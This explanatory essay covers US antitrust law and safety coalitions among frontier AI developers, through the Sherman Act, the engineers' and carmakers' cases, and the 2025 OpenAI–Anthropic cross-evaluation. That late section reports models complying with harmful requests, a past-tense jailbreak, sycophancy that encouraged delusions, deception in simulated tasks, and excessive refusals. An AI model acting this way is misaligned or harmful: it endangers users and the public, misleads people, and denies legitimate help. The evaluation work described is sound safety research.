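# Antitrust law and safety coalitions of leading AI developers

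## Safety coalitions and the rules on agreements between competitors

Competition law, called antitrust law in the United States, prohibits cartels, monopolisation and harmful mergers. Courts and regulators are suspicious of agreements between competitors, because rivals who coordinate can raise prices, sell less or stop improving their products. Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the current limit of capability, compete with each other. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind offer similar models to similar customers and hire from the same small pool of researchers.

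A safety coalition is a group of competing frontier developers that shares information, pools resources or accepts common limits to reduce risk. The question of whether American law permits one became pressing in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on the industry to slow its gains in capability until safety research catches up. The heads of two rival companies joined the call the same day, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a client note from the law firm Holland & Knight. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that a lawsuit over alleged coordination to slow the technology followed. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether an agreed slow-down counts as ordinary safety cooperation or needs special protection.

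### Why rivals would want a coalition

Being cautious takes a developer time and money. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, write that it involves testing a system during development, studying its social effects before release, and being willing to delay or abandon it. A company that does this pays for the work and may lose the advantages of being first, such as customers who find it inconvenient to switch later, or early access to scarce hardware and talent. The benefits go largely to others, including people who never bought the product. Rival developers also benefit, because avoiding an accident spares them the regulation that might have followed.

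Askell and colleagues call this a collective action problem, a situation in which everyone would do better if all cooperated but each expects to gain by defecting. They set it out as a game between two developers. To cooperate is to keep up an acceptable level of investment in safety, and to defect is to let it drop. Write *a* for a developer's payoff when both cooperate, *b* when it cooperates alone, *c* when it defects alone and *d* when both defect, and let *p* be the probability it assigns to the other's cooperation. Cooperation is then rational for it if

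*p·a + (1 − p)·b > p·c + (1 − p)·d*

Suppose, for illustration, that *a* is 6, *b* is 0, *c* is 8 and *d* is 2. The left side is then 6*p* and the right side is 6*p* + 2, so defecting yields 2 more than cooperating however much the developers trust each other. Both defect and get 2 each, when they could have had 6 each by cooperating. If a contractual penalty or a liability rule lowers *c*, the reward for cheating, from 8 to 5, the right side falls to 3*p* + 2, and cooperating is the better choice when *p* exceeds two thirds.

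The five quantities in the formula correspond to the five factors that Askell and colleagues think favour cooperation: more trust, a larger shared gain, a smaller loss from being the only cautious one, a smaller gain from being the only reckless one, and a worse outcome if everybody is reckless. A coalition can improve several of these at once. If members let one another see their development work, they have more reason to trust each other. Sharing safety research also reduces what each member loses by being careful, since no member has to fund all of it alone.

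The paper acknowledges limits to this argument. The argument assumes at least a moderate advantage in being first, and in many industries latecomers have done better. Modeling competition as a single round also overstates the problem, because companies that meet repeatedly can reward and punish each other. Drug makers also race to market, but they do not generally neglect safety. The most plausible explanation, according to the paper, is that regulation, liability and customer pressure deter carelessness. A coalition is therefore one remedy among several. It matters more where these outside pressures are weak, as Askell and colleagues judged them to be for AI in 2019, and where the leading developers are close together, because a small lead is then worth more.

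The same paper points to a difficulty for the law. A price war is also a collective action problem. The sellers would all be richer if they stopped, but each has a reason to keep cutting prices, and customers benefit when the sellers fail to agree. Antitrust law exists to prevent sellers from solving this kind of problem by agreement. A race to cut safety gives companies the same incentives but harms the public. Askell and colleagues stress that developers can cooperate on safety while competing on everything else, and they recommend pooled research only where it complies with antitrust law.

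### Forms of cooperation, from the mildest to the riskiest

Nicholas Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, has catalogued what developers could do together, with a long table of options in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) and a shorter list in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026). Any ranking of the main options by legal risk is rough, because so much depends on the terms of the particular agreement.

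Sharing incident reports carries relatively low antitrust risk. Developers tell each other about safety failures and near misses so that other companies can avoid repeating them, and this information is technical and mostly about the past. Sharing becomes legally risky when it includes commercial information, such as a planned release date or a price, because rivals who know each other's plans can compete less hard without ever agreeing to do so.

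In joint testing, developers write common tests for dangerous behaviour or attack each other's models to find weaknesses the makers have missed. The tester learns little of commercial value from a model already on sale, but may infer from an unreleased one what the rival is about to launch.

Pooling computing power and staff would let developers run longer and more demanding safety tests, and would help small companies that could not otherwise afford them. But developers also use computing power and researchers to compete with each other. An arrangement that puts these resources under joint control, or that extends to who may hire whom, affects how hard the members can compete in their ordinary business.

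A common standard can be harmless if it only specifies how to measure a risk, so that results from two companies are comparable. Once it determines which models a member may release, it begins to control what reaches the market, and a standard that outsiders cannot meet may also shut them out.

Agreements to pause carry the most legal risk. In a pause agreement, developers promise to stop work on certain models, or to hold back their release, under stated conditions, such as a failed safety test. Lawyers use the term "output restriction" for an agreement between competitors to make, develop or sell less than they otherwise would. Felstead expects most of the milder forms of cooperation to survive a legal challenge but sees "considerable risk" in a contract to pause, even though he thinks a coordinated pause could be the most useful safety measure available.

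### What Section 1 forbids

The main U.S. rule on agreements between competitors is Section 1 of the *Sherman Act* of 1890, which bans every "contract, combination in the form of trust or otherwise, or conspiracy" that restrains trade among the states or with foreign nations. A violation is a felony. A company can be fined up to $100 million, and an individual can be fined up to $1 million and imprisoned for up to ten years. Prosecutors typically reserve criminal charges for clear and intentional violations, such as fixing prices or rigging bids, and bring most other cases as civil suits.

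A plaintiff must first show an agreement, though it need not be a signed contract. The Justice Department's manual, which Felstead quotes, refers to an "agreement, understanding or meeting of the minds". In a criminal case the agreement is itself the offence, and prosecutors need not prove that anyone carried it out. On that view, a pause agreement could create legal exposure on the day developers sign it, even if no model ever fails the test.

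For Section 1 to apply, the agreement must also be between separate firms. An agreement between two competitors, such as Google and OpenAI, to delay a model would meet this requirement, but an order from Google's management to Google DeepMind to do the same would not, because it stays inside one company.

A developer that slows down alone therefore does not violate Section 1, however large the effect on the market. Felstead draws this conclusion for a voluntary pause with no express or implied agreement behind it. He adds that courts have refused to treat tacit coordination alone as a violation, citing the Supreme Court's 2007 decision in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly*. So a developer may hold back a model because it saw a rival do the same and found the rival's reasons persuasive. The legal risk arises when the two talk first and a plaintiff can argue that their matching decisions came from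 an understanding. In the terms of the game above, the law restricts the promise that would raise *p* but leaves developers free to cooperate alone and collect *b*, the payoff that makes them reluctant to try.

The last element is that the agreement restrains trade unreasonably. The word "unreasonably" does not appear in Section 1, but the statute would be unworkable without it, because even two people who form a partnership restrain trade in some sense when they stop competing with each other. Courts therefore ask whether a restraint is unreasonable, and they have two main ways of deciding.

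Some types of agreement are illegal per se, which means that a court condemns them without examining their effects or the reasons for them. Once the plaintiff has proved that the agreement exists, the court "simply proceeds to judgment", according to a speech from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal competition agencies. Price fixing is the standard example. If two developers agreed never to sell their safest models below a certain price, so that each could be sure of enough income to pay for safety research, the agreement would be illegal even if their purpose was sincere and the research valuable. Courts ordinarily treat market division and output restrictions the same way.

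Everything else, including most Section 1 cases, falls under the rule of reason, by which a court weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. The FTC says the inquiry covers the nature of the agreement, the harm that could arise from it, and whether it is reasonably necessary to achieve its benefits. For example, two developers might jointly write a test of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon, with each running the test on its own models and deciding for itself how to respond to the result. A court would ask whether the project slowed anyone's releases or leaked business plans, and would weigh any such harm against improvements in the products and savings from not duplicating work. The developers would probably win. However, the benefits must be to competition, and in a 1978 case about engineers' bids the Supreme Court refused to accept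 safety as a justification for suppressing competition.

The choice of test often settles the case, since plaintiffs tend to win under the per se rule and defendants under the rule of reason. Lawyers for a coalition would therefore argue first about which test applies. They could argue that the agreement is an ancillary restraint, a limit on competition that is reasonably necessary to a lawful joint activity. The *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*, which the Justice Department and the FTC issued in 2000 and have since withdrawn, allowed such a limit to escape automatic condemnation even if it would be per se illegal standing alone. A promise not to release a partner's model while testing it has a fair claim to that treatment, but a promise by every member to train no larger models for a year, with no joint work attached, has a much weaker one.

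Felstead recounts that in *NCAA v. Board of Regents*, a case about college athletics, the Supreme Court declined to apply the per se rule because a league cannot offer contests unless rival teams agree on the rules. Developers could also argue that their industry needs some shared limits, but the comparison is strained because a company can build and sell an AI model without any agreement with its rivals.

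### Who can sue, and for what

No single authority decides whether a coalition goes unchallenged. Four groups can bring antitrust cases, and each has its own powers.

| Who sues | On what basis | What they can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | Sherman Act, by civil suit or criminal prosecution | Court orders to stop the conduct; after a conviction, fines and prison terms |
| Federal Trade Commission | FTC Act, which forbids unfair methods of competition | Consent orders, cease-and-desist orders and injunctions; civil penalties if a company breaks an order |
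| State attorneys general | Federal antitrust law, for residents or for the state as a buyer; the state's own antitrust law | Damages and injunctions |
| Private parties | Federal antitrust law other than the FTC Act; state antitrust law | Treble damages and injunctions |

Private plaintiffs come last in the table, but businesses and individuals seeking damages bring most antitrust suits, according to the FTC's guide to the enforcers. They have a strong incentive to sue because the Clayton Act lets them recover treble damages, three times the proven loss, as the FTC's *The Antitrust Laws* explains. If subscribers could prove that an agreement between developers had cost them $200 million, the award would be $600 million. Such a loss would be hard to prove when the product is a model that nobody released, but even a weak claim for that much money is expensive to defend against.

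This division of powers explains why a federal promise not to sue offers only partial protection. The Justice Department can issue a business review letter, a written statement of whether it intends to challenge a proposed arrangement, and the two agencies can publish general guidance. Both kinds of document cover only the agencies' own intentions. They do not change the Sherman Act or remove anyone else's right to sue under it, so a state attorney general or a customer can still go to court. California has also enacted its own ban on monopolisation, which Legal 500 describes as a separate basis for enforcement from 2027. The federal promise itself may not last because, as Felstead points out, a new administration can change its enforcement priorities.

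Judges in private cases may not follow the agencies' view. Business lawyers found the agencies' 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors useful for advising clients, but with a handful of exceptions the guidelines "failed to gain significant traction with the courts", according to the American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Comments on Revised Competitor Collaboration Guidelines* (2026). Judges cited them far less often than the agencies' merger guidelines, even though disputes over cooperation between competitors reach a decision on the merits more often than merger disputes do. A statute could block private suits, but it would need to cover state as well as federal claims.

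### Three ways the law can stand in the way

People who call antitrust law an obstacle to AI safety may have different problems in mind, and a remedy for one can be useless for another.

The law may forbid some arrangements, and the clearest candidate is a bare agreement to slow down or withhold models. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that opponents can characterise commitments to slow capability gains as agreements to restrict output or innovation, and that existing statutory protections cover these commitments only in part. This is an assessment of risk, and a court might see a narrow, temporary pause differently. But if a court did find the agreement illegal, clearer guidance would not make it legal. The developers would have to redesign it, persuade Congress to change the law, or persuade the government to impose the pause itself, in which case companies would be following the law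 rather than an agreement with their rivals.

The law may deter even a lawful arrangement. Managers who cannot tell how a court would rule face certain legal fees for an uncertain benefit, and drop the idea. They had less official guidance after December 2024, when the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their 2000 guidelines. The agencies opened an inquiry into new guidelines in February 2026 and later extended the deadline for public comment to May 21 (Justice Department, *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment on Guidance*, 2026). The law firm Cadwalader's *In a Once-In-A-Generation Opportunity, the FTC and DOJ Seek Public Comment* (2026) says the agencies recognised that the lack of guidelines may be deterring useful collaborations. In October the Justice Department was reportedly still considering an update (Mondaq, *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*).

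It is hard to say how much safety work this uncertainty has prevented, because companies rarely publish the projects they dropped on legal advice. Anthropic has asked for clarity on what developers may do together, so the question troubles at least one of them, although a company may also welcome legal protection for other reasons. The old guidelines would not have settled much either. Their "safety zones" covered collaborators with a combined market share of 20 per cent or less, or research projects with at least three independent rivals, and Felstead doubts that either limit would help frontier developers. Some practitioners think the fear is exaggerated. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, by the antitrust lawyer Miller, argues that the companies have more room for collective safety work than the debate implies. If so, a business review letter or sensible guidelines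 might be enough for milder forms of cooperation, although private suits would remain a risk.

Finally, antitrust enforcement may end a coalition that is already running. Section 4 of the Sherman Act gives federal courts the power to "prevent and restrain" violations, and lets a judge issue a temporary order before the final decision. A coalition could therefore have to suspend its work while its legality is still in dispute, perhaps partway through a shared testing programme. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs can seek injunctions too, so a friendly federal administration does not remove the risk. A coalition can also close without a judgment, because its members may prefer to settle with the FTC by a consent order, under which a company admits no violation but has to give up the disputed practice.

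## Two precedents: engineers' bids and carmakers' smog controls

Competitors have defended their agreements on grounds of public safety before. In 1978 a society of American engineers argued in the Supreme Court that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, and lost. That case is the main authority against a company that uses safety as a defence in an antitrust suit. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the largest American carmakers over a joint programme to reduce smog, accusing them of using it to delay the equipment they were supposed to be developing. Their programme closely resembles a pool of safety research among rivals.

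### The ban on competitive bidding

The National Society of Professional Engineers had about 69,000 members, some 12,000 of them consulting engineers who designed bridges, factories and airports for a fee. In July 1964 it adopted an ethics rule against competitive bidding. Engineers could not give a client any figure that allowed price comparisons until the client had chosen an engineer. The client would choose by background and reputation, then negotiate a fee with that engineer alone. If the talks failed, the client could start again with another. If a client insisted on bids, the engineer had to try to change the client's mind and, if that failed, withdraw from the job.

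The Justice Department sued the Society in 1972 because its members had agreed to keep price out of the choice of an engineer. The Society had not fixed fees, or even a method of calculating them.

The Society replied that the rule protected the public, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). It argued that designing an economical structure takes expensive testing and calculation, and that an engineer who has bid low to win the job has a reason to skimp on both. Fees came to about 5 per cent of construction costs, while the engineer's work determined 50 to 80 per cent of them, so a client who saved on the fee could lose far more on the building. The Society also argued that clients who always took the lowest bid, whatever the bidder's ability, would put lives at risk.

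The trial court struck down the rule without considering whether price competition had ever caused bad engineering. The Supreme Court took the case to decide whether the trial court should have considered this. It held that the question did not matter and ruled against the Society. A court could likewise reject AI developers' defense of an agreement even if they proved how dangerous their models are.

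### Why the Court rejected the safety defence

Under the rule of reason, courts consider only arguments about competition, however reasonable other arguments may be. The Court illustrated this with an English case from 1711, in which the seller of a bakery promised not to compete with the buyer. The promise was limited to the bakery's area and to a set period. Such promises made bakeries easier to sell, which gave people more reason to build one up. The gain and the loss were both in the market for bakeries, so a judge could compare them.

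The engineers' rule could make buildings safer only by keeping fees up. If fees fell anyway, engineers would face the same temptation to do poor work, and the rule would achieve nothing. The Court concluded that this defence confirmed the harm the government had alleged.

The Court gave safety no special treatment because Congress passed the Sherman Act on the assumption that competition improves every part of a bargain, including quality, durability and safety, by letting customers choose among rival offers. The Court accepted that this assumption might sometimes be wrong. A client might sensibly refuse to take bids, or an engineer might sensibly decline to quote a price before understanding the job, and neither would break the law by deciding this alone. But the Society had made the decision for every client, on simple and complicated projects alike. Congress had told federal agencies to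 choose their own engineers in much the same way, but this did not help the Society, because one buyer's decision to do without bids does not entitle sellers to agree to withhold them from all buyers.

Mistakes in many other kinds of work can also kill. The Court mentioned cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts, and reasoned that an exception for dangerous products would in effect repeal the statute. It called the Society's argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

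### What the ruling excludes and what it leaves open

Under the ruling, defendants cannot justify an agreement to limit competition by arguing that competition in their industry is itself harmful. They may still argue that the agreement makes competition work better or gives customers a better product.

Suppose two AI developers agree to release nothing before June because, they say, rivalry forces both to cut testing short. A court that followed the engineers' case would give this justification no weight. Now suppose the same developers test each other's models and say that this uncovers faults neither would have found alone, giving customers more reliable products. The court would have to consider that claim, and the developers might win on it.

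The Court also left some smaller openings. In a footnote it mentioned earlier decisions upholding safety-related limits on how companies market a product, provided the limits had no anticompetitive effect and were reasonably ancillary to protecting the public from harm or the seller from liability. The Society could ask the trial court to approve a narrower rule aimed only at deceptively low bids. It could also lobby Congress, as the government accepted, and Congress had already exempted farm cooperatives, insurers and some joint newspaper operations from the full reach of the Sherman Act. Frontier developers could likewise campaign together for a law that made all of them slow down, but the campaign would not protect a private agreement to slow down in the meantime.

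Only five justices supported the part of the opinion that defines the rule of reason. Justice Blackmun, joined by Justice Rehnquist, agreed that the bidding ban was illegal, but because it was far too broad, applying even when a client had given several engineers complete information about the project. He did not want to decide that benefits other than competition can never count. He gave the example of a medical association that sets minimum standards of competence, which may reduce the number of doctors but which the profession may need. Lawyers defending an AI safety standard that some developers cannot meet would probably start from his opinion, although a majority did not join it.

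The trial court's order, as amended on appeal, went beyond the rule itself and barred the Society from publishing any official opinion stating or implying that competitive bidding was unethical. The majority held that free-speech rights did not prevent this, because the order was a reasonable way to undo the effects of the violation. Chief Justice Burger dissented on that point. By the same logic, an industry body that lost a case over an agreed pause might have to stop recommending pauses to its members.

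### How later courts have applied it

In *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), a group of dentists had agreed not to send X-rays to insurers, which used them to check whether a cheaper treatment would be adequate. The dentists argued that insurers who relied on X-rays alone would refuse to pay for care that patients needed. The Supreme Court rejected this as the same argument the engineers had made, that customers with more information would make dangerous choices. The Court also answered an objection that matters for AI, that insurers might care too little about safety because they pay for the treatment while patients bear the risk to health. It replied that insurers compete for the business of patients and their employers, which gives them a reason to offer adequate care.

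*United States v. Brown University* (1993) had a different outcome. The eight Ivy League universities and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had agreed to give financial aid only according to need, and met to agree on how much the family of each student admitted to more than one of them should pay. A trial court ruled against the arrangement after a "quick look", an abbreviated inquiry that Felstead describes as a test for agreements whose harm is obvious to anyone with a basic grasp of economics. The federal appeals court in Philadelphia sent the case back for a full hearing of MIT's claims that the agreement freed money for poorer students, gave them a choice of universities they could not otherwise afford, and improved everyone's education by making the student body more varied. Engineers and dentists had withheld something their customers wanted, whereas MIT claimed to be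 offering more people a better product. The parties settled before any court decided whether the claims were true.

In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), the Supreme Court again considered the subject, this time in a case about limits on what universities may give their athletes. The college sports association asked for lenient treatment because its rules served social and educational aims beyond commerce. The Court unanimously refused, citing the engineers' case, and said that such requests belong before Congress. But it left room for the argument that a restriction makes a product more appealing to customers. The trial judge had accepted, in part, that some fans value college sport because the players are not paid professionals. She struck down the limits on education-related benefits, such as graduate scholarships, and left other limits on pay in place. The Supreme Court upheld her order and warned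 judges against second-guessing every detail of a joint venture.

A safety coalition would therefore have to defend its purpose by showing how it benefits its customers. A court can weigh the argument that hospitals will buy a model that three rivals have tried and failed to break, but the Supreme Court has repeatedly said that arguments about making humanity safer should go to Congress.

### The carmakers' pool

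Exhaust fumes caused about 60 per cent of American air pollution in the late 1960s, according to TIME's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy*, and the federal government had encouraged carmakers to work together on a remedy. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association under Section 1, alleging that they had worked together since at least 1953 to hold back smog controls. The European Commission later accused German carmakers of something similar.

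The case centred on a cross-licensing agreement of July 1955, under which the members shared their patents on pollution control equipment. The Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association* (1981), a later appeal in the same case, lists the practices that allegedly accompanied the agreement. The companies agreed to develop all such equipment without competing. They assessed outsiders' patents jointly, and if one member obtained a licence, the others were to get terms at least as good. They agreed to install equipment only on a common date, which they then postponed three times, and they restricted publicity about their research.

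One of the disputed devices, developed by General Motors, fed unburned gasoline from the crankcase back into the engine. It cost the buyer between $5 and $10. The companies fitted it to all cars starting with the 1963 models, but the government said they could have done so a year earlier. The government also said that executives had falsely claimed new exhaust controls were technologically impossible for the 1966 models, and that the companies had installed them only because firms outside the industry had developed similar devices.

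The government had to explain how the pool could slow the spread of good technology, since sharing patents should speed it up. It argued that the average buyer will not pay more for a car that pollutes less, so a carmaker gains little by selling one. But a carmaker can profit by inventing a better device, persuading regulators to require the lower emissions the device makes possible, and selling licences to rivals that cannot otherwise comply. Each company also has to keep up its own research in case a rival does this first.

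The pool weakened both motives. A member that made a breakthrough could no longer use it against the others, and members that saw each other's unpublished results knew nobody was about to overtake them. All could then work at the speed of the slowest member, which the government called the industry "laggard". When they gave regulators a joint estimate of what was technically possible, there was no rival estimate to compare it with.

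Nobody proved this in court. A grand jury had investigated for eighteen months without returning an indictment, the companies denied wrongdoing, and the Ninth Circuit expressly declined to approve or disapprove the government's theory. Chrysler warned that the charges would "inevitably inhibit" the joint work on pollution that the government said it wanted.

### The decree and its relaxation

After eight months of negotiation, the parties settled in October 1969 by a consent decree, a settlement that a judge enters as a binding order. The companies admitted nothing and paid no damages. States, cities and private claimants tried to join the case, hoping to force a trial or an admission to use in their own claims for treble damages. The judge turned them away in the order approving the decree, *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of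 California, 1970), but he had the Justice Department keep the grand jury's evidence where claimants could obtain it if they showed good cause.

Despite the settlement, the companies also faced suits from twenty-two states, local governments and individuals. The appeals court dismissed these suits in June 1976, as Environmental Law Reporter's *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1976) records. The private plaintiffs did not try to prove how much delay the pool had caused, and an earlier ruling, *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, notes their concession that proof of any specific delay was not at issue.

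The decree prohibited the conspiracy. It also barred the carmakers from exchanging unpublished technical information about pollution controls and from filing joint statements with the agencies that set emission standards, which are kinds of conduct that companies in other industries engage in every day. These two bans were to lapse after ten years unless the court extended them. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) replaced the whole decree with a looser one.

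| Conduct | Decree of 1969 | Decree of 1982 |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing unpublished technical information | Banned for ten years | Allowed within otherwise lawful joint research |
| Joint statements to regulators on emission standards | Banned for ten years | Allowed, but no agreement to refrain from individual statements |
| Agreeing to delay the installation of equipment | Banned permanently | Banned until November 1987 |
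| Patents covered by the 1955 agreement | Royalty-free licences for any applicant | Royalty-free licences for patents issued or filed before the 1969 decree |

The reasons for the change appear mostly in a 1979 order in which the trial judge refused to extend the two temporary bans. By then fuel economy had arguably overtaken smog as a national concern. Equipment that reduces emissions can increase fuel consumption, and the judge thought that solving both problems would take the combined efforts of the industry's experts. The government had itself begun to encourage cooperation. The Justice Department had approved an arrangement for General Motors to supply Chrysler with two prototype emission systems and consulting engineers, and President Carter had announced a joint research programme that the ban on sharing information would have obstructed.

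The Ninth Circuit reversed this order in April 1981 and asked for further findings. The Justice Department, which had brought the appeal, then changed its position and agreed in August to let the bans lapse. The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, objected. In November, in *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc.* (1981), the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California cancelled the deal because the Department had skipped steps the law requires, including a public explanation of the effects on competition and a period for comment. The looser decree followed a year later.

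It still required companies to send the Justice Department any agreement with another manufacturer to restrict publicity about research or to assess an outsider's patents jointly. Even if the Department did not respond, it could sue later.

### What happened to the research

There is little evidence on whether research improved after the pool ended. In 1978 the government told the court that the bans had helped create a "healthy competitive climate" and had contributed to recent advances in emission control. But it was asking the court to extend those bans, and the court's summary of the government's case does not compare research spending or inventions before and after 1969.

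Such a comparison would be hard to interpret in any case, because Congress passed a much stricter Clean Air Act in 1970 and carmakers fitted catalytic converters to most new American cars from the 1975 models onwards. In material in the Congressional Record from the 1977 Senate debate, supporters of stricter limits attributed progress to the standards. They argued that carmakers do only "the technological minimum" unless the law requires a jump to more advanced equipment. This competes directly with the government's explanation. If they are right, breaking up the pool mattered less than setting standards its members had to meet.

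The pool had also done real technical work. An appendix to the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's 1982 judgment lists hundreds of reports that the companies had exchanged in the two years before the decree, on subjects including measuring instruments, test procedures and exhaust systems. Toyota supplied a paper on catalytic converters in August 1968, and General Motors supplied another in May 1969 on how a converter performed with unleaded fuel. The companies were therefore already discussing the technology that cleaned up American cars in the 1970s, so its later success is poor evidence that the break-up produced it. But this research does not refute the charge of delay, because companies can study a device together and still agree not to install it.

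### Applying the smog case to AI

Like the carmakers, frontier developers have customers who will not pay the full value of safety, since much of the benefit goes to other people. Sharing research costs makes safety measures less expensive to develop, but the smog case suggests that sharing can also remove the fear of falling behind. A developer that expects a rival to announce a much better defence against misuse has a reason to work on its own defence, but if shared reports show that no rival is close, it can safely wait.

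The danger would be greatest if developers coordinated the introduction of safeguards. For example, a filter might block requests for help with biological weapons but also refuse some legitimate questions from scientists. Every developer might be willing to install it but worry about losing customers by moving first. An agreement that all will install it on 1 March solves that problem. But it also means that nobody installs it in January, and if testing runs late, the members may agree to wait until June. The government complained that carmakers had delayed the crankcase device in the same way.

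The 1982 decree suggests a way to keep the benefits of sharing. The carmakers could do research together, but each had to remain free to decide when to install the results and to tell regulators what it thought was possible. An AI coalition's agreement could likewise let any member adopt a safeguard early, exceed a common standard or tell a regulator that the others are too pessimistic. These terms would not guarantee that the agreement is lawful, but they would make it harder to describe as a pact to do less on safety.

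The carmakers were accused of agreeing to delay smog-control devices while they kept selling polluting cars. AI developers who agreed to pause would instead hold back dangerous systems until they had safeguards, as if the carmakers had agreed to stop selling cars without the devices. The moral difference is large, but it may matter little in law, because the engineers also claimed to be restraining something dangerous, and the Court refused to examine whether they were.

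### Does harm to third parties make AI different?

The best argument for treating AI differently starts from the Court's own reasoning. The justices trusted competition to protect safety because customers can choose among rival offers, but that protection is weak when the customer does not bear the risk. A company that buys an AI model to write software bears almost none of the loss if the same model later helps a stranger spread a pathogen. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, sees possible merit in this argument. Because the risks are catastrophic and diffuse, and fall largely on people outside any transaction, a court might be more charitable to a pause that is triggered by a failed test and independently monitored.

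A defence lawyer could take the point further with the dentists' case. The Court reasoned there that insurers, who pay for care, have a reason to protect patients because they compete for them. Buyers of an AI model have no such reason to protect the victims of a pandemic. Liability would not deter developers enough either, because although an engineering firm or its insurer may be able to pay for a collapsed bridge, no developer could pay for millions of deaths. And customers cannot learn from a disaster on that scale and take their business elsewhere. The lawyer would conclude that the assumption behind the engineers' case is false for this class of risk.

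The strongest reply is that the U.S. Supreme Court considered harm to outsiders and still rejected the defence. People who drive across a bridge, for example, have no contract with its designer. The Court referred to products that injure "the public at large", and it was willing to assume that competition sometimes makes matters worse, but it denied that judges may decide when this is so. A judge who accepted the AI argument would have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe and how much a particular pause reduces it, largely on evidence that the defendants control. Congress, by contrast, can hold hearings, attach conditions and change its mind.

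The smog case strengthens the reply, because air pollution also harms third parties. The government sued to make carmakers compete on pollution control rather than manage it by agreement, while regulators set the limits. It had a good reason, since companies whose customers do not pay for safety may profit as much from agreeing on too little of it as from agreeing on enough. If the market neglects outsiders, that is a reason for someone to intervene, but it does not show that the sellers should.

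The reply is more convincing as a prediction of what an American court would do, but it depends on Congress acting in time. The engineers could wait for a statute because any harm from bad designs would come one building at a time, and legislators could respond to it. A single AI catastrophe might leave legislators no chance to respond. That is a serious argument for passing a law in advance, but judges have no authority under the 1978 opinion to act on it themselves. The argument would be more useful earlier in a court case, as a reason to examine an unfamiliar kind of agreement under the rule of reason instead of condemning it per se. The developers would then still have to show a benefit to competition.

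## Joint testing and threat sharing between AI developers

Frontier developers already cooperate on safety, mostly by exchanging information. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, and six American technology companies agreed to warn each other about attacks and dangerous capabilities. The legal risk depends mainly on what the companies tell each other.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

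In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their in-house safety tests on models the other had already released. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both used the public developer interfaces. Each company relaxed some of its external filters for the other, because a filter that blocks a harmful request also hides how the model would have answered it. They exchanged results before publishing them on 27 August, to reduce the chance of misunderstandings.

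*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise. An automated auditor built on Claude played the user in about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns, and a Claude model scored the transcripts. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often cooperated with plainly harmful requests, such as one for a bomb recipe or for advice on attacking a sporting event, when the auditor's background instructions encouraged this. In most cases the auditor only had to ask. Overall, OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well as Anthropic's models, but it was too cautious in about 4 per cent of these extreme scenarios, compared with less than 1 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. Every model except o3 was sycophantic to some degree, meaning that it tended to agree with users and flatter them. In the worst conversations,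 a model first suggested that the user seek help but later encouraged the user's apparent delusions.

OpenAI (2025) found that both Claude models and o3 scored perfectly on a test of keeping a hidden password secret. On factual questions without web access, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the time, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more errors. OpenAI also put 60 forbidden questions to each model in about 20 disguises. The Claude models were most vulnerable to questions phrased in the past tense. They would list tactics for promoting racism if the user asked which had worked historically. In a further test, OpenAI ran each model 100 times on each of 13 simulated tasks that gave it an incentive to deceive someone. The rates of deception hardly differed between the two companies' models.

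These figures are not a sound basis for ranking the companies, because OpenAI had designed almost all the deception tasks to catch its own smaller models, and its automatic grader marked some of Claude's subtler refusals as failures. The exercise was more useful for finding faults that a model's developer had not looked for. OpenAI valued Anthropic's tests of unusual behaviour, such as whistleblowing. Bowman and colleagues write that no single research team can explore every productive idea for a test.

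The engineers in the 1978 case withheld prices from their clients, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic gave customers more information about what they were buying. They released it to everyone at once, including developers that had not taken part. It would be hard to show that this harmed competition.

### Why they tested only released models

Testing a model is most useful for safety before its release, when the developer can still fix it or hold it back. The exercise covered only released models. GPT-5, which OpenAI launched in early August, was not yet available during the testing. Anthropic also left out o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because it did not work with the interface Anthropic's tools supported best. Anthropic also could not run tests that depend on reading a model's private reasoning.

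Felstead suggests that the two companies kept to released models "potentially" because they feared that work on unreleased ones would attract regulators. This is conjecture, and although the International Center for Law & Economics, a research organisation, repeated it in its 2026 comments to the federal agencies (ICLE), its only source was Felstead's article. There are other plausible explanations. An unreleased model is a trade secret, and giving a rival access to it creates a security risk. Companies may also prefer to keep a first attempt simple. Anthropic has asked for clearer antitrust rules, so its lawyers may well have raised the issue, but that does not establish that antitrust concerns determined the decision.

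### The Frontier Model Forum

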